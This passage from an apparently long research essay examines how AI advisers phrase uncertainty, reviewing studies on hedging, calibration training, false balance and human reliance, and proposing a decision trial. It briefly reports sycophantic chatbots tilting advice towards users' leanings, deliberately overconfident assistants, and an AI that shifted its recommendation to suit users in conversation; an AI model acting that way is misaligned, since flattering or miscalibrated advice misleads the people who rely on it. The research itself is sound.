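| With the description, and hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| With the description, and hedges when the model was unsure | 60% | 50% | 54% |

The researchers needed to know the right answers to place the hedges in the third row, so a real model couldn't match that result unless it could predict its own mistakes much better. The hedges in the fourth row are more realistic. They fell on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, and cut acceptance from 57% to 41% on the wrong moves but from 87% to 49% on the right ones. People who saw these hedges scored no higher than those who saw only the description, and lower than the 64% they would have scored by rejecting every move.

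Describing the piece reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points without requiring the model to detect its own errors. Similarly, a model giving advice can state the assumptions the firm can check. If it writes "This assumes that a repair in Chicago costs $80" instead of "costs may vary," the sales director can spot a wrong figure. But strategic advice is much harder to check than a puzzle piece, and the participants' choices had no consequences.

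Evidence from question answering is harder to interpret. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes an experiment with 404 people in which "I'm not sure, but..." made participants less likely to agree with the system and more accurate. "It's not clear, but..." had weaker, nonsignificant effects. Poelitz and colleagues cite what appears to be the same experiment, but report that hedges reduced reliance without improving accuracy.

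### Training a model to choose its hedges

Ordinary training may discourage hedging. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* cites a 2024 finding that human preference data, which developers use for training, is biased against hedged text. A developer who wants informative hedges therefore has to reward them separately.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) first used reinforcement learning to train a model to state a confidence for each sentence that matched how consistently it gave the same answer. A second model then turned those numbers into words. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match between wording and consistency, Llama 3.1-8B rose from 0.60 to 0.82 and Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.83. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with a prompt designed to help.

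The researchers compared this with the method in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), which fine-tunes a model on answers whose hedges match its confidence. That method reached 0.66 for Llama and 0.67 for Qwen, but Qwen's accuracy fell from 55% to 38%.

Both methods match the wording to the model's own consistency, but a model can be consistently wrong. After the two-stage training, Llama was right 41% of the time, and its underlying confidence had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.24 it would have scored by stating 41% every time. A simpler version of the reinforcement learning matched the model's consistency less closely (0.77 instead of 0.84 for the stated numbers) but had a better Brier score of 0.20. For advice, it makes more sense to train the probabilities against real outcomes first and then train the wording to match them.

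In the human evaluation, people strongly preferred the two-stage method's wording to the earlier method's. They judged whether it was natural, varied, helpful and suited to the context, so their preference doesn't show that they would infer the right probability from it.

### When the evidence is lopsided

Some questions deserve a plain answer. Suppose the bicycle firm wants to ship electric bicycles without a certificate that customs requires, and customs has turned back 97 of the last 100 such shipments. An adviser who writes that there are good arguments on both sides creates false balance, which *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one. False balance often begins as an honest attempt to be fair, but treating both sides equally suits differences of opinion, not facts that anyone can check.

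Proper scoring rules penalise false balance too. If the true chance that customs will refuse a shipment is 97%, an honest forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.03, while a "balanced" forecast of 60% has a worse score of 0.17. Forecasting 100% adds less than 0.001 to the honest forecast's score, so "Customs will refuse the shipment" is almost as accurate as "97%", and the firm may find it easier to act on.

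This argument for answering without hedges holds only if the evidence strongly favors one side, and Tetlock's hedgehogs were also sure that it did. If the true chance of refusal is 75%, claiming certainty instead of 75% worsens the expected Brier score from 0.19 to 0.25. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for a false claim of certainty has no limit, so "almost certainly" is safer when a mistake would do serious harm.

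An adviser can weigh several views and still reach a firm verdict. Ben might consider that customs officers sometimes overlook a missing certificate, and that a broker might obtain one while the ship is at sea. He could then conclude that neither is likely enough to matter and write, "Don't ship until you have the certificate." In explanations of equal length, Karvetski and colleagues' superforecasters and trained forecasters used slightly fewer tentative words but weighed opposing views slightly more, which suggests that hedging and weighing views are separate habits.

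Current models don't necessarily give in to pressure for false balance. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three models with users who were sceptical of established science, and none of them shifted towards false balance. Llama used almost three times as much language asserting the scientific consensus. But a developer who rewards a model for presenting rival views on every question may teach it to invent a second side, so the training data should include cases where a good answer dismisses the alternative in a sentence.

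Advice can also be firm when the forecast is uncertain. If an American warehouse is worth building only with at least a 50% chance of profit, and Ben puts that chance at 35%, he can tell the company not to build it without hedging. He can also say what order from the retailer would change his mind.

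## Testing whether the advice leads to better decisions

A more accurate probability helps the firm only if it changes the firm's decision. Ben's estimate of 35% settled the warehouse question because the firm needed at least a 50% chance of a profit. The firm would have made the same decision if he had said 15% or 45%.

### When a better probability changes a choice

Suppose a project returns 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and its true chance of success is 50%. An overconfident adviser says 90%. The table shows what happens at different costs.

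| Cost | Average profit at the true 50% | Apparent average profit at 90% | Loss from believing the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| 60 | −10 | 30 | 10 |
| 80 | −30 | 10 | 30 |
| 95 | −45 | −5 | 0 |

An overconfident adviser's exaggeration does harm only when the project costs between 50 and 90. At a cost of 60, for example, it makes a bad project look good. At 20, the overconfident adviser and an honest one both recommend going ahead, and at 95 both advise against it.

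If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 100, believing the adviser loses an average of 8 per project. More generally, a firm that hears *q* when the true chance is *p* loses an average of

$$100\times\frac{(q-p)^2}{2}.$$

The squared gap is also how much the wrong forecast worsens the expected Brier score, so training on that score reduces the average harm over many decisions with evenly spread costs. A single firm has only one cost, so a large improvement in the score may not help it, while a correction from 62% to 58% could keep it from taking on a bad project.

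Some improvements in forecasts can't hurt anyone who acts on the probabilities. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes the condition for this, which comes from the statistician David Blackwell. Both sets of forecasts must be well calibrated, and the better set must be a more spread-out version of the other with the same average. For example, suppose half of all projects have an 80% chance of success and half have a 20% chance. An adviser who says 50% every time is calibrated, but if each project costs 60, the firm would reject them all. An adviser who can tell the projects apart would let the firm accept the good ones and make an average of 20 on each. If each project costs 10, the firm would accept them all with either adviser, so the better forecasts would neither help nor hurt.

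### How people use a model's advice

These calculations assume that the firm believes its adviser completely, but people usually move only part of the way toward advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people played city managers. They forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a grant, saw advice, and then forecast again. When only one adviser was available, their final forecasts moved on average 55% to 65% of the way to the advice. A different way of averaging gave 38% to 44% and put the human expert first instead of the AI, so the study doesn't show which adviser people trusted most.

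If people treat probabilities similarly, a director who starts at 40% and hears 90% will end up at about 70% and approve a project that costs 60. If the same director hears 50% instead, they will end up at about 46% and turn it down.

The players' forecasts became more accurate after they saw the advice, but some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering, because the study had no comparison group that revised its forecasts without advice. The researchers wrote the advice beforehand instead of using a live model. In some rounds, players had to type a short code to see one AI's advice, and 20 of the 69 never obtained it.

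*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested live conversations with 1,510 people on 30 kinds of decision, including investments, donations and tax calculations. People said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot told to support their leaning, or nobody. About 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised favoured the person's leaning, compared with 77% for the chatbot told to support it.

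The ordinary chatbot moved people away from their first leaning. Without a conversation, the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions differed by about 1.03 standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22, while the sycophantic chatbot's effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the ordinary chatbot to push people further apart.

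Moving towards the middle isn't always an improvement, since a person's first leaning may be right. But the ordinary chatbot also reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. Somewhat one-sided advice can apparently still help by mentioning things people have overlooked. The experiment tested only the usual advice and less balanced advice, so it can't show whether going from 62% to an even split would help further.

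People's opinion of advice is a poor measure of its effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), Maier, Wong and colleagues analysed data from 572 people, some of whom served as advisers. The others decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They rated the AI adviser as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by more than 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

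The reported test is consistent with the AI's advice having done anything from lowering donations by about £10 to raising them by £1, compared with no advice. Donations may have been similar after the two kinds of advice partly because the advisers suggested similar amounts, averaging £36.70 for the AI and £35.90 for people. A developer who relied on the ratings would have concluded that the AI gave much better advice, although it had recommended roughly the same amount more persuasively.

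### Trials that changed the adviser's confidence

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 126 people to AI advisers that were all right 70% of the time but differed in stated confidence. Participants guessed which city a photograph showed, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own.

| AI's average stated confidence | Gain in people's accuracy after advice |
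|---|---|
| 60% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 7.2 points |

People accepted more wrong answers from the overconfident AI and rejected more right ones from the underconfident AI. Only 26% of the people using the overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants about the miscalibration and gave them feedback. Most then recognised it, but they also trusted the AI's answers less, and their results did not improve significantly.

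Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found the opposite in four tasks, where exaggerating a calibrated AI's confidence made people's final answers more accurate. The two results may be compatible. Suppose a person starts at 50%, hears a correct estimate of 80% and moves 60% of the way, to 68%. The AI would have to say 100% to bring that person to 80%. Vodrahalli and colleagues chose how much to exaggerate using a model of how people respond to advice, whereas an adviser with a fixed tendency to overstate has no such model.

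Exaggeration is also riskier when costs vary. A person guessing which of two cities a photograph shows only needs to know which is likelier. But a firm deciding whether to pay 90 for a project that returns 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails needs to know whether the chance of success is 80% or 100%. If the chance is 80% but the firm believes an exaggerated figure of 100%, it will invest and lose 10 on average.

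Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, adjusted probabilities to allow for how people perceive them. Their formula implies that people treat a stated 90% as about 79% and a stated 10% as about 17%. In tests on rain forecasts and loans, people's decisions followed the adjusted predictions more closely than ordinary calibrated ones, but that doesn't show that the decisions were better. It seems safer to state the unadjusted probability and work out what it means for the user, as in "At 50%, this project loses 10 on average."

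Users can learn to correct for an overconfident adviser if they quickly find out when it was wrong. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), people used an AI's stated confidence to judge whether its answer was right. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten of 50 rounds to 87% in the last ten. But in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), where participants weren't told the right answers, they did not adjust to how helpful the assistant was. A firm seeking advice on one American launch won't get 50 rounds of feedback, so it needs an adviser that is already calibrated.

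Advice can also affect how people judge later cases without help. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 300 novices learned to recognise cancerous blood cells while watching a model that was right 94% of the time. Some saw the model's original probabilities, which understated how often it was right, and others saw well-calibrated ones. All groups became slightly more accurate, but only those who saw the original probabilities became better calibrated themselves. A trial that scores only the decisions people make with the model present would miss such effects.

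*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial most like the one needed here. In it, 991 people each used one of three assistants to forecast six quantities, including a stock index and the number of refugees reaching Europe by sea. One assistant followed the habits of superforecasters. Another used the same model, GPT-4 Turbo, with instructions to be overconfident and ignore historical rates. The control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts. The table shows errors in standard deviations of the control group's errors.

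| Assistant | Average person's error | Without the Bitcoin question | Error of the group's median forecast | Without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasting | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Overconfident | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Weaker model | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

Across all six questions, the first two groups' average errors did not differ significantly. The difference became significant, in favour of the superforecasting assistant, only when Schoenegger and colleagues left out a question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Some people may have confused this with the price of a bitcoin, and the overconfident assistant's users did better on that question because they gave much higher numbers. This explanation is reasonable, but the researchers had not planned to drop the question.

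The superforecasting assistant also had instructions to use comparison classes, present arguments for and against, and state its uncertainty, so even a clear win wouldn't have shown which of these helped.

### Trials that showed evidence for several answers

Two trials tested the proposal in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) that software should offer evidence for and against each option instead of a recommendation. In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues asked people whether a house's price was low, medium or high. People who saw evidence for all three answers made better decisions than those who saw a recommendation and the evidence for it. They followed wrong predictions less often, but rejected right ones slightly more often.

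Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no significant improvement when people estimated whether someone earned more than the median income. Participants had to click to see the arguments for and against, and engaged with them only superficially. Le and colleagues displayed the evidence automatically, which may explain part of the difference in results.

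Neither trial tested an adviser like Ben, who weighs the alternatives and then recommends something. Adding analysis to a recommendation may not improve decisions. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), analysis written by a language model did not significantly change people's accuracy or their reliance on an AI's recommendation.

### The case for committed advisers

Anna's defenders could argue that a firm needs to commit to its strategy, because a half-hearted entry into America is likely to fail. Suppose the project costs 60, and a sales team that believes in it raises the chance of success from 50% to 65%. If Anna puts the chance at 90%, the team believes her and works hard, and the firm makes 5 on average. An adviser who says 50% persuades the firm not to enter, so it makes nothing.

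But an honest adviser could say, "The chance is 65% if you commit fully and 50% if you don't." This separates confidence in the forecast from commitment to the plan. If people work harder only when they hear 90%, Anna still has an advantage, but none of the trials above measured how well people carried out a plan. Her advantage also depends on how much the extra work helps. If it raises the chance only to 55%, her exaggeration costs the firm 5.

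An adviser with a bold thesis might also think of options that a cautious one would miss. Anna, convinced that cities are turning away from the car, might suggest renting cargo bicycles to city governments. If that costs 30 and has a 50% chance of returning 100, the idea is worth 20 on average, more than the 10 the firm saves by avoiding the original project. Tournaments and most of these trials give people the options in advance, so an adviser can't earn credit in them for inventing one.

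Even so, the firm could use Anna's idea without accepting her odds. Considering rival answers can also produce ideas, since Puri and colleagues' models produced more correct diagnoses when trained to list several. The firm could therefore have a model argue for several bold theses separately, then use a calibrated forecast to choose between them.

The argument for combining committed advisers has the best evidence, since averaging helped Tetlock's hedgehogs catch up with his foxes. Averaging helps less when the advisers' errors overlap more. If four advisers are each typically off by 20 points, their average will be off by about 10 when their errors are independent, but about 18 when the errors correlate at 0.7. The trial by Schoenegger and colleagues doesn't settle whether people who consult one model share too many errors, because the median forecast with the overconfident assistant was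 the most accurate across all six questions but the least accurate when the Bitcoin question was excluded.

People are also bad at combining forecasts from several advisers themselves. In some rounds, Liu and Sinchaisri gave two advisers equal and opposite errors, so a simple average of their forecasts was exactly right. Participants' final forecasts were still off by 24.9 on average, compared with 30.3 with ordinary advice, and the difference could be due to chance. Many kept some of their own first guess or favoured one adviser. A firm that consults several committed advisers should therefore use software to average their forecasts.

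### The missing trial

None of these trials varied calibration and rival hypotheses separately in a current model's advice and then scored people's decisions. A trial could do this with four versions of the advice.

| Group | Reasoning | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The model's usual answer | The model's usual estimate |
| Calibrated | The model's usual answer | Calibrated estimate |
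| Rival hypotheses | Several explanations, weighed together | The model's usual estimate |
| Both | Several explanations, weighed together | Calibrated estimate |

Every answer should be about 300 words long and include a probability and a recommendation. They all need a probability because just seeing a number may change people's decisions. The model should receive the calibrated estimate before it writes, so that its argument fits it.

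A fifth group should get no advice but have a chance to reconsider. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) describes such a control group, whose members saw their first answers again and could revise them.

Each participant would read about a real venture, estimate the probability that it will meet a stated target, and decide whether to invest. They would then read the advice and give a new probability and decision. Investing would return 100 if the venture meets its target, and the cost of investing would vary at random between 10 and 90. The main result would be the average profit from the final decisions, while the Brier scores of the final probabilities would show whether participants' beliefs improved too. The ventures should resolve after the trial, so that neither the participants nor the model can know the outcomes.

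The trial needs many ventures as well as many people. With only six questions, as in the 2023 experiment with forecasting assistants, one unusual question can change the result. In the opening example, investing 60 in a venture with a true 50% chance of success either makes 40 or loses 60. Even if everyone followed the advice, the trial would need about 200 such ventures on which the advisers disagreed to have an 80% chance of showing that staying out was better. Since the advisers will often agree, 400 ventures is a sensible minimum.

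The trial would have 2,000 participants, with 400 in each of the five groups and ten ventures per person. If one person's results on different ventures correlate at 0.1, the trial could detect a difference of about 0.09 standard deviations between two groups, ignoring chance differences in which ventures are chosen. It could also detect whether calibration helps more when the advice weighs rival hypotheses, but only if the extra benefit is at least about 0.12 standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot in the study by Conlon and Schwardmann reduced errors by about that much, so a smaller trial could easily miss a useful effect.

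Measuring only profit could hide indecision. If rival hypotheses make people reject every venture, their choices will look good when a venture costs 60 and has a 50% chance of success, but bad when the same venture costs 20. The researchers should therefore report results by cost. They could also let people pay 5 to postpone a decision and see more evidence, then count how often people pay when the evidence couldn't change the right choice.

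People may also ignore the advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people knew that an AI had been right about 76% of the time, but were right only 49.8% of the time after seeing its answers. Explanations then raised their confidence but not their accuracy. To detect whether people are ignoring advice, the researchers can calculate the profit of an imaginary participant who always follows it. If that participant does well and the real ones don't, the advice is good but people aren't using it. If the imaginary participant does badly too, the model needs better forecasts or better recommendations.

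Some people may reject good advice (under-reliance) while others accept bad advice (over-reliance), and an average would hide both. In a small experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), with 30 people per group, an assistant gave supporting explanations to users who distrusted it and counterarguments to users who trusted it. Under-reliance fell from 65% to 44% among the distrustful users, and over-reliance fell from 56% to 42% among the trusting ones. The same approach might help here, but it would need a separate trial.

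The analysis should include people who barely read the advice, because for a developer choosing how a model should advise the public, an answer that people stop reading is a worse answer. Schoenegger and colleagues excluded those who never engaged with their assistant, as they had planned. A later trial should also allow live conversation, because a model may change its advice to suit the user. When Maier and colleagues asked their AI directly how to divide the £97, it gave everything to charity all 20 times, but in conversation it suggested donating less than half.
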